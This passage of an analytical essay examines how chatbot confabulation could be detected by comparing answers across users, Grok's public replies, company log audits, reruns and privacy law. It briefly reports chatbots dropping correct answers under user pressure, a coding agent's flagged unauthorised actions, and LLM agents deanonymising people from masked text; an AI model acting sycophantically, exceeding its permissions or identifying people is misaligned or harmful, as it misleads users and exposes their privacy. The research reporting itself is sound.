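Groups can also create disagreement on purpose. In the UNESCO test, chatbots abandoned correct answers about climate science when users objected. A few dozen people could therefore get contradictory answers to almost any question by pushing the chatbot in opposite directions, and all their transcripts would be genuine. Some would have a motive, as Yelp's business owners did. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) mentions a case in which users also subverted the ratings in X's own system for correcting posts.

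Forging an answer is even easier, because anyone can edit a screenshot. In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States, and images of absurd ones spread quickly. Some were real, including one that recommended glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza, but others were fake. At the end of the month, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that the summaries giving dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression had never appeared.

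Reid encouraged people who saw such images to run the search themselves. This is sensible, but if the summary doesn't appear again, the image may be fake, Google may already have corrected the answer, or the answer may vary between searches. Google can check its records, but it has an obvious interest in the outcome. The real pizza answer wasn't a confabulation in the narrow sense, because the system had taken it from a joke on a web forum.

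To fake a contradiction, a forger needs to fabricate only one of the two answers. The other can be a genuine one that anyone can obtain, which makes the pair look more credible.

### Links and fixed question lists

A link to a chatbot conversation is better evidence than an image of one. Several chatbots let users publish a conversation as a page on the company's own website, so readers can see that the company's servers hold that text. This rules out simple editing but not staging, because the page may leave out stored memories or standing instructions that influenced the answer. An organiser could remove most accidental differences in context by asking contributors to turn off memory, start a new conversation and paste in an agreed question, though contributors could still cheat.

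Choosing the questions before seeing any answers also removes the bias towards striking answers. Several organisations already do this. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has routinely asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim it is checking, just before publishing its article. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

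These organisations check chatbots' answers against facts they have already established, so they don't need to find disagreement between conversations. Their lists can catch errors that a chatbot repeats across conversations, which comparing users' conversations misses. But a list built from false claims already in circulation is unlikely to catch something a chatbot invents about a minor politician.

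A group of users could use the same method on questions whose answers nobody has checked. If 1,000 volunteers each asked five questions from a list of 250, every question would get 20 answers. By the earlier calculation, if a chatbot gives one answer 95% of the time and a conflicting one 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that the 20 answers to a question would include at least one conflict. SparkToro had 600 volunteers for its test of shopping recommendations, which suggests that recruiting 1,000 is feasible. Choosing the questions would be harder, because they need to be obscure enough to make the chatbot guess but still matter to somebody.

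### A chatbot that answers in public

Grok's public replies on X avoid several of these problems. Each reply has its own web address, so a reader can check that it is real. Users have been able to tag Grok under any post since March 2025, and hundreds may ask about the same post. Readers found the conflicting replies about Grok's suspension by chance, but researchers have also searched its public replies deliberately.

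DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) is the clearest demonstration that Grok gives users conflicting answers. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war from 12 to 15 June 2025. An AI-generated video of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins got over 6.8 million views, and users tagged Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Grok denied in some replies that the airport had been destroyed and confirmed in others that strikes had damaged it, sometimes within the same minute. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some said the video contained the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

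The invented text is confabulation by almost any definition, and someone who had never seen the video could have detected it by comparing replies. DFRLab found that before X displayed a *Community Note*, a correction that users write and rate, 31% of the replies confirmed the damage at Tel Aviv. If two users had asked independently during that period, there was about a 43% chance that Grok would confirm the damage to exactly one of them.

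The note made Grok more accurate, though some replies still called the video real. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Users who asked before and after the note appeared could have received opposite answers because the evidence had changed. This can't explain the contradictions within a single minute, unless the note appeared during that minute.

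DFRLab also found that Grok consistently told users, in more than 170 replies, that it couldn't verify a post's claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Grok repeatedly said that a second AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real, and cited genuine news reports about the strikes. Its replies about the video were wrong but had some basis, and users who compared them might have become more confident in the false answer.

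People have continued to use Grok for this purpose. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported 1.8 million mentions of Grok on 28 February 2026, the first day of a new Middle East conflict, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material about the conflict and sometimes answered accurately, citing professional fact-checkers such as the Persian-language service Factnameh.

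The publication Indicator has built a public dashboard of the posts that prompt the most English-language fact-checking requests to Grok. According to Mantzarlis, it shows the number of requests for each post and a single "median" reply. Showing how the replies split would be more useful for finding contradictions, and the dashboard already groups them by post.

### Replies that few people read

Public replies don't help much if nobody compares them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They searched one minute at a time to get around X's limit on search results, then retrieved the request behind each reply and the post it concerned. This gave them 169,137 request-reply pairs covering 69,157 posts.

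The median Grok reply had been displayed only 44 times and had no likes, reposts or replies. In the sample, 76.8% of users had asked Grok just one question. So the typical user gets one answer and probably doesn't see what Grok told anyone else. Although the contradictions are public, finding them takes a researcher with access to X's data.

Only 17.8% of the requests asked Grok to verify something. Another 36.6% asked for information, and the rest included jokes, arguments and requests for images. Two replies under the same post may therefore answer different questions, so a program looking for contradictions would first have to match the requests. Slightly over half of the requests were in languages other than English, so the record is a promising place to look for errors that appear in only one language. Bobek and colleagues did not assess whether the replies were accurate.

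Only 4.9% of the posts that users had asked Grok about received a Community Note, and posts with more requests were not significantly more likely to get one that raters found helpful. Contributors to Community Notes don't seem to treat many questions to Grok as a sign that a post needs checking. They may also be losing interest. Indicator reports that, in a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. If Grok is replacing Community Notes, X is losing some of the people best placed to notice Grok's mistakes.

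### Grok compared with fact-checkers

The largest study of Grok's accuracy on X is *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026). They collected English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI service with an account on X, between February and September 2025. According to *Fact-check?*, the September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275 requests.

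Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. In the February 2026 version, which used a sample of 100 posts, the gap was wider, at 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. The newer figures are more favourable to Grok partly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less.

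Professionals who had time to look into these posts still gave different ratings about 40% of the time. Many of those differences presumably involve the "uncertain" category, so they aren't direct contradictions. Even so, they suggest that many posts on X lack the single, stable answer that makes disagreement informative. If Grok called such a post true for one user and uncertain for another, the difference might be due more to the post than to any fault in Grok.

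The February version also tested Grok models available through the developer interface. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account on X did, and not significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. An audit that used only the developer interface would therefore give too favourable a picture of what X's users see. The public account may use a different version of the model or less computation for each reply, or the surrounding thread may influence its answers.

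When users asked both Grok and Perplexity about the same post, the two agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

### How often Grok contradicts itself

These studies don't report how often Grok gives two users opposite verdicts on one post. The counts in *Fact-check?* allow a rough estimate, though the paper doesn't include one.

For their paper, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify the verdict in each reply as true, false, mixed or declined. After excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 23,572 verdicts of true or false on 19,042 posts. In one robustness check, they dropped every post with conflicting verdicts, which left 18,809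 posts, so 233 had received both true and false verdicts.

Only posts with at least two verdicts could have received conflicting ones. Setting aside one verdict for each of the 19,042 posts leaves 4,530. Every post that Grok judged more than once accounts for at least one of these, so there are at most 4,530 such posts, and at least 5.1% of them (233) received conflicting verdicts. If Grok had judged each of these posts three times, there would be 2,265 of them, and the share would be 10.3%.

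However, the model that classified the replies also makes mistakes. Wack and Warren had two people classify 100 of the replies. Where a person and the model had both chosen true or false, one person differed from the model on about 3% of replies and the other on about 4.5%. Suppose the model misreads verdicts at a rate $e$ somewhere in that range, independently each time. Two replies that really agree will then appear to conflict with probability

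$$2e(1-e)$$

which is roughly 6% to 9%. The table compares the 233 observed conflicts with the number that misreadings alone would produce if Grok had never contradicted itself.

| Verdicts on each post judged more than once | Number of such posts | Share with an observed conflict | Conflicts expected from misreading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4,530 | 5.1% | about 260 to 390 |
| Three | 2,265 | 10.3% | about 195 to 295 |

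Misreading could therefore account for all 233, but it may not. The error rates rest on only two and three disagreements, so the true rate could be much lower. The model may also misread similarly worded replies in the same way, in which case its mistakes would create fewer false conflicts. The next step is to read the replies on those 233 posts. Wack and Warren have released the identifiers needed to find them, although some of the posts may have disappeared since.

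Wack and Warren's counts imply that 338 posts showed a milder inconsistency, first getting a mixed answer or a refusal and later a firm verdict. This number is even less reliable than the 233, because the human coders and the model disagreed mostly about whether a reply was mixed.

The sample is also poorly suited to finding conflicts. A 10% sample includes both verdicts in a given pair only 1% of the time. Since this one contains at least 4,530 pairs of verdicts on the same post, the full record for those two months probably contains 450,000 or more. Someone with the full record could compare only replies from the same hour, which would remove most cases where Grok changed its verdict because of new evidence. Such cases could be common. Users had asked Grok about 94% of the posts that had a displayed Community Note by the time of the study before the note appeared, and the median delay was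 7.3 hours.

Even taken at face value, a conflict rate of 5% to 10% is far below the 43% for the airport video. DFRLab highlighted that video because Grok's replies to it were so inconsistent, so it is a poor guide to Grok's usual behaviour.

The rate is also low compared with how often a second model's verdicts differ from Grok's. Wack and Warren used Perplexity's search-based model to judge the central claims of 600 sampled posts. When it gave a clear verdict on a post that Grok had called true or false, that verdict differed from Grok's 18% of the time. Some of those differences will be Perplexity's mistakes, and the two samples aren't strictly comparable. Still, for posts on X, asking a different model once seems to raise more doubts about Grok's verdicts than asking Grok again.

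## What company logs add to rerunning a question

Wack and Warren had only a tenth of the relevant requests to Grok, so most pairs of conflicting replies were missing from their sample. The company that runs a chatbot avoids this problem because its *platform logs*, the records it keeps of conversations, cover private exchanges as well as public ones. It could therefore collect contradictions that no group of users would ever find. Whether this is worthwhile is less clear, since the company can also put any question to its own model again.

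### The steps of a log audit

A search of the logs for contradictions would have four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation, rewrites the user's factual questions so that they make sense on their own, and notes what the chatbot answered. "When did she die?" has to become a question about a named person.
2. A program finds equivalent questions, meaning questions for which any right answer to one is also a right answer to the other.
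3. The program compares the answers to equivalent questions, using a test for contradiction like the one in SelfCheckGPT.
4. For each question, it counts how many users got each answer. Each user counts once, since someone who asks for a new answer five times would otherwise look like five people.

The second step is the hardest because a million questions make about 500 billion pairs, far too many for a language model to judge. The program would have to turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then have a model judge only the closest pairs.

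The matching program misses a comparison if it treats "When was the treaty signed?" and "What year is the treaty from?" as different questions. It can also create a false conflict by matching questions that only look the same. Two users who ask for "the deadline to register to vote" may live in different states, or one may want to register by post and the other in person. Two users may also ask about different people with the same name.

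Even a small share of false matches can produce more reported conflicts than the real ones, which are probably rare. Suppose the program finds a million pairs of questions that seem to match, but 3% are false matches whose right answers differ. If 2% of the correct matches contain a real conflict, the audit will report 19,400 real conflicts and 30,000 false ones. The program could avoid many of the false ones by matching only questions with the same place, date and language, but it would have fewer pairs to compare.

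### Clio

Anthropic already has a system that groups conversations on a large scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation, which they call *facets*. It calculates some directly, such as the number of turns, and has a model write others, such as the topic.
2. It makes an embedding of one written facet and uses a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort the conversations into clusters.
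3. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and gives it a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by other facets, for example by how often Claude refused.

To test Clio's sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would cost about $490,000, which a large company could easily afford.

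Four measures protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation and out of the summary of each cluster. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Another model then reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no cluster that reached the analysts contained private information.

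In this form, Clio could not find contradictions. Even one of its narrower clusters, on explaining and analysing cancer immunology research and treatments, could include thousands of different questions. The 94% figure is for broad categories and doesn't measure how well Clio would recognise two versions of one question. The privacy measures also remove much of what an audit would need. A contradiction requires only two users, but a minimum of 50 conversations would hide a question that only 20 people had asked. Clio's privacy rules also cover anything that could identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people, and models are especially likely to confabulate about subjects that obscure. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour and may miss some discussions of public figures.

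When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. It found a network of accounts this way that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. A log audit would also look for a pattern that isn't visible in one conversation, and would need similarly detailed access. Users may find its purpose harder to accept than catching spammers.

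Even with these limits, Clio could help an auditor find weak topics without reading anyone's conversation, if a count of contradictions were attached to each cluster of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar with Anthropic's safety filters. For each cluster, they compared how often the filters flagged conversations with another model's ratings of how concerning they were. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they differed revealed mistakes, such as filters flagging the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters.

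### How companies measure errors in real conversations

Companies check facts in their users' conversations, but mostly without comparing different users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details, gave the conversations to the new model, and measured how often it made any factual error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations that users had flagged for errors. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

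The second measure could help test the first premise. If OpenAI reran the flagged conversations many times on the model that made the errors, it would learn how often false answers given to real users recur. That would be better evidence of whether errors vary or repeat than any experiment with trivia questions, though only for errors that users notice.

Another method checks single answers against outside sources. According to AIgazine, OpenAI tested the older GPT-5.2 Thinking on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used a model with web access to grade the answers. About 0.8% of the claims were wrong, and 5.8% of the responses had at least one major error. This method needs only one answer to each question, and it can catch errors that appear in every user's answer. But the grader can also make mistakes, and the web may have little information on obscure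 subjects.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tests the model for both factual errors and "input hallucinations". It also tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in, which covers some of the sycophancy that comparing users' conversations would reveal.

People find it hard to agree on what counts as an error in real conversations. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, examined 400 conversations from a public collection recorded in 2023, each with two questions and two answers. They judged that 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) contained a hallucination, using a broad definition that includes failing to address the question. Three people independently checked 200 of the conversations, and their agreement scored 0.591, where 0 is chance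 and 1 is perfect. The models are very old, so the error rate is a poor guide to current chatbots.

Only nine of the 251 errors contradicted something else in the same conversation. An overseer who reads one transcript at a time will therefore rarely see a contradiction and needs a second answer, which doesn't have to come from another user.

### The case for rerunning the question

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot is guessing the date of an obscure treaty. It could wait for enough users to ask, match their questions and compare the answers, or it could immediately ask the chatbot the same question a hundred times itself. Rerunning the question avoids errors in matching questions and doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations. It also works on the day a new model comes out, before users have received any false answers.

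The objection is strongest for rare questions. If users ask a question $\lambda$ times on average in some period, independently of each other, the chance that at least two ask it is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

Even two askings may not produce a conflict. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability $p$ and an incompatible one the rest of the time. The chance that both answers turn up in the logs is

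$$\left(1 - e^{-\lambda p}\right)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda(1-p)}\right)$$

| How often the company gets an answer | Two or more answers | At least one conflict, answers split 50–50 | At least one conflict, answers split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask 0.1 times on average | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Users ask once on average | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| Users ask 5 times on average | 96% | 84% | 22% |
| Users ask 20 times on average | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
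| Company reruns the question 100 times | 100% | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

For a question in the first row, the company could produce a contradiction in minutes by rerunning the question. It would have to wait a very long time for one to appear in its logs, and the model may have changed by then.

Real questions arrive less evenly than the formula assumes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week before the midterms were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day. Such bunching helps an audit because it makes repeated questions more likely. If one obscure question in a hundred is asked ten times on average and the rest are never asked, the overall average is still 0.1, but the chance that a question is asked at least twice doubles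 to about 1%. The bunching can come too late, however, to help a user who was given the wrong registration deadline, because in many states the real deadline had passed by Election Day.

Sorting the questions has the opposite effect. To rule out false alarms, an overseer might compare only conversations from the same week and in the same language. If a question is asked five times a month on average, spread evenly over four weeks and five languages, the chance that at least two askings fall into the same group is only 42%, compared with 96% if the whole month is treated as one group.

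The most exact repetitions in the logs may come from coordinated accounts rather than ordinary users. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts with an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play and concluded that they were coordinated. An audit that counted accounts would treat such a network as hundreds of independent people.

Rerunning every question a hundred times would take roughly a hundred times as much computing as answering each one once, whereas the answers in the logs already exist. But if a thousand people have asked the same question, a hundred reruns add only a tenth to the computing used to answer them, so using the logs instead saves relatively little. Reruns add proportionally far more computing for the millions of questions that one person asked once, and the logs contain no second answer to those.

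### What reruns cannot replace

The logs can supply questions that the company's staff would probably not think of, such as what the capital of Irion County is. This is a good reason to use the logs, but not a reason to compare users' answers. The company can draw questions from the logs at random and rerun them, including those that only one person has asked. OpenAI's test on flagged conversations also starts from real questions, but it depends on somebody having noticed the error, whereas a random sample can include a plausible wrong date that nobody questioned.

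A better reason to compare users is that their conversations provide different real contexts. Identical reruns can't expose a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes. But the company could also test for this without a second user, by taking one logged conversation, reversing the user's stated belief, and seeing whether the answer changes.

OpenAI has shown that replaying recorded contexts is practical. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated how the model would have handled more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The new model received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users. These tests concerned unauthorised actions, but the same approach would work for factual questions.

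A company that reruns a question in edited contexts can only test the differences it thinks of. It may reverse the user's stated belief and ask in ten languages, but never suspect that the chatbot answers differently after a long conversation about cooking. Comparing logged conversations in which many users asked the same question can reveal an influence that no one suspected. This is probably the best reason to look for contradictions in logs, though it applies mainly to popular questions.

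Logs also preserve what past versions of the product told people. The company may have kept an old model, but it can't easily recreate that day's search results or the exact instructions and memories, so a rerun in December can't establish what a voter was told in October. Outsiders can build their own record by regularly asking a fixed list of questions. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that chatbots' answers were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with candidates shifted over time. Such a record can show that the product changed, but not which users received a false answer.

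### The dispute over election answers

The 2026 midterms prompted a public argument about whether rerunning questions gives a fair picture of a chatbot. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study in which the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search products. The consultancy did the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

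Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were inaccurate or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

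Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, replied that part of the study had used the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had checked Claude's answers through that interface against those on the web and found them comparable. Neither side has made its evidence public in enough detail to settle this.

Companies have made the same reply before. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that, after an earlier test found that chatbots gave poor election answers, a Meta spokesperson said the public would not use Llama 2, the model in the test, and that Meta AI mostly sent people to official sources. The testers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces "don't always provide the same answers" as the chatbots' websites. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes building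 data from Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with state and local officials, into ChatGPT. A test of the underlying model alone would presumably miss that data.

Testing a model through the developer interface can make it look better or worse than the public product. Renault and colleagues found that Grok models on the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than Grok's public account did, whereas Anthropic suggested that the interface made Claude look worse. So an outside tester can't apply a standard correction. The company can avoid the problem by rerunning questions through the complete product, or by checking its logs to see what voters were told.

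The company could find wrong deadlines in its logs without looking for contradictions, because the official deadlines are public. IFPG's error rates don't show how many contradictions the company would find, because they don't separate errors that vary between answers from errors that repeat. Rerunning the question or comparing conversations could expose the varying errors, but only a check against the official dates would catch the repeated ones.

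ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes an error that someone comparing conversations would be more likely to catch. In two responses, the model Muse Spark gave the date of Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. If it usually gave the right date, anyone who compared several users' answers would have noticed the discrepancy.

NPR also ran its own test, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots initially refused to say whom to vote for. After two or three prompts, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. The test shows that a refusal can depend on who asks and how persistently, but the difference isn't confabulation, because the voters' stated views explain much of it. Aciman said that requests for voting choices appeared in only about 0.01% of US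 Claude conversations in a sample from late September, a figure that only Anthropic could supply because only it has the logs.

### Access for outside researchers

In the European Union, researchers may soon get a legal right to some of ChatGPT's data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. The resulting duties apply from January 2027.

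*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get data under Article 40. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data for studies of "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public health. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is public on the service's interface. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so the second route would be of little use for finding contradictions between them.

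It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. Users can chat without triggering a web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, which suggests that ordinary chat might not be covered. They argue that it could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the law covers only search, researchers could ask about answers that used a web search but not about those generated without one, where confabulation is probably more common.

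A vetted researcher might not need transcripts. A study of elections might need only the number of users in each country who asked when to vote, and how many got each answer. A study of treaty dates would have more trouble qualifying, because a wrong treaty date is hard to present as a systemic risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic voluntarily began a pilot with outside research groups, chosen partly because it already knew them. According to Anthropic, the researchers write a fixed set of questions, Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample, and the system groups similar answers to open-ended questions. A researcher could ask which registration deadline the assistant gave for Michigan and get back something close to the counts that a log audit needs. Claude would only have to copy a date from each conversation. If the researcher instead asked whether the deadline was correct, Claude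 might accept a wrong date because it would have given the same one.

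## Privacy limits on pooling transcripts

The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot never read a conversation and received only totals and short descriptions of each group. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

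The argument's fifth premise is that collecting contradictions doesn't have to expose users. The pilot supports this for broad patterns across roughly 250,000 conversations per study. But a contradiction may involve only two people, so it is much harder to report without revealing something about them.

### What transcripts contain

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. The median user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in WildChat conversations, even though WildChat's users did not have to create an account.

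Deleting messages that state personal details gives users only limited protection. Zaman and Garimella removed messages that a model had flagged for stating details such as the user's age, gender or religion, then asked the same model to infer users' country, gender and age group from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify the age group of anyone aged 45 or over. Even after such deletions, pooled transcripts can therefore reveal personal details about some users and lead to false conclusions about others.

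An overseer can check whether two users got different dates without knowing anything about the users. But to tell whether the chatbot was guessing, being sycophantic or weaker in one language, the overseer needs to know what each user believed and which language they used, and details like these often describe the person.

### Naming people from masked text

Language models have made it cheap to identify a person from a description. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The same method apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic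 had published after removing identifying details.

Removing names from transcripts doesn't stop models from identifying the speakers. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they could check every guess. The five best model configurations each identified 47–48% of the people. Wen and Li then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

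Ordinary chatbot users would probably be identified far less often than these rates suggest. The people in both tests had published a good deal about themselves, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. If chatbot transcripts were equally identifiable, which nobody has established, a pool of transcripts from a million users would still expose about 34,000 of them.

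In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most closely resembles pooling chatbot conversations. They selected 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person by combining a rough location, a job, a research topic and the timing of events, none of which would have been enough alone. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people, so Ko and colleagues could confirm the match, but the agent had no list of the group's members.

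This result gives some reason to pool separate questions rather than whole histories. A reader can learn little about a person from their question about a treaty date, but much more if it appears alongside their job applications and travel plans.

### Leaks and court orders

Users have already exposed many conversations by sharing them. In the summer of 2025, search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by link. Those users had selected an option to make the page discoverable, but many seem not to have understood what that meant, and OpenAI withdrew the option. Search engines also indexed hundreds of thousands of shared Grok conversations. Meta's AI app had a public feed, where some people posted medical and legal questions apparently without realising that strangers could read them. A user audit that used shared links as evidence would need to keep them out of search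 engines.

Courts can also demand conversations that nobody chose to share. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over that sample with identifying details removed.

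OpenAI delivered it in December, but according to Сизов it allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. The newspapers also say that an OpenAI engineer revealed in April 2026 that the company already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal searches. In July the newspapers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites user protection, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November the newspapers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

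The newspapers' complaint about redaction would also apply to an audit for contradictions, because a program that blacks out every name and place will black out the subject of many factual questions. If a company builds a searchable pool of conversations to find false answers, litigants with different aims can ask for it.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that wants to use stored personal data for a new purpose generally has to show that the purpose is compatible with the original one, or get users' consent. To judge compatibility under Article 6(4), it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned and what safeguards exist. A company could plausibly argue that checking its chatbot's answers is part of running the service. That argument is weaker if the company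 shares transcripts with outsiders, although the GDPR's rules are looser for scientific research.

The company can't avoid these rules just by anonymising the conversations first. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but anonymising personal data is itself a use of it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, says this step needs a legal basis. The company can normally rely on its earlier basis only if anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes. For sensitive data such as health information, the company also needs one of the exemptions in Article 9.

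Under the draft, a dataset can safely be treated as anonymous if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can match a record to other data about that person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about them. A dataset that fails any of these tests needs further analysis. The likelihood of identification has to be insignificant for everyone in the dataset. If one user in 100,000 remains identifiable, the law covers the whole pool unless the company handles that user's data separately.

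Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it, so counts from which a university can learn nothing about any user may still be personal data for the company that holds the original transcripts. The GDPR also gives rights to the people users ask about. If a chatbot invents a birth year for a minor politician, the answer is information about her, so the GDPR would still apply to the audit even if every trace of the users were removed.

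Some of this may change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, and the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that EU lawmakers were separately discussing changes to the GDPR that involved its definition of personal data.

### Minimum group size

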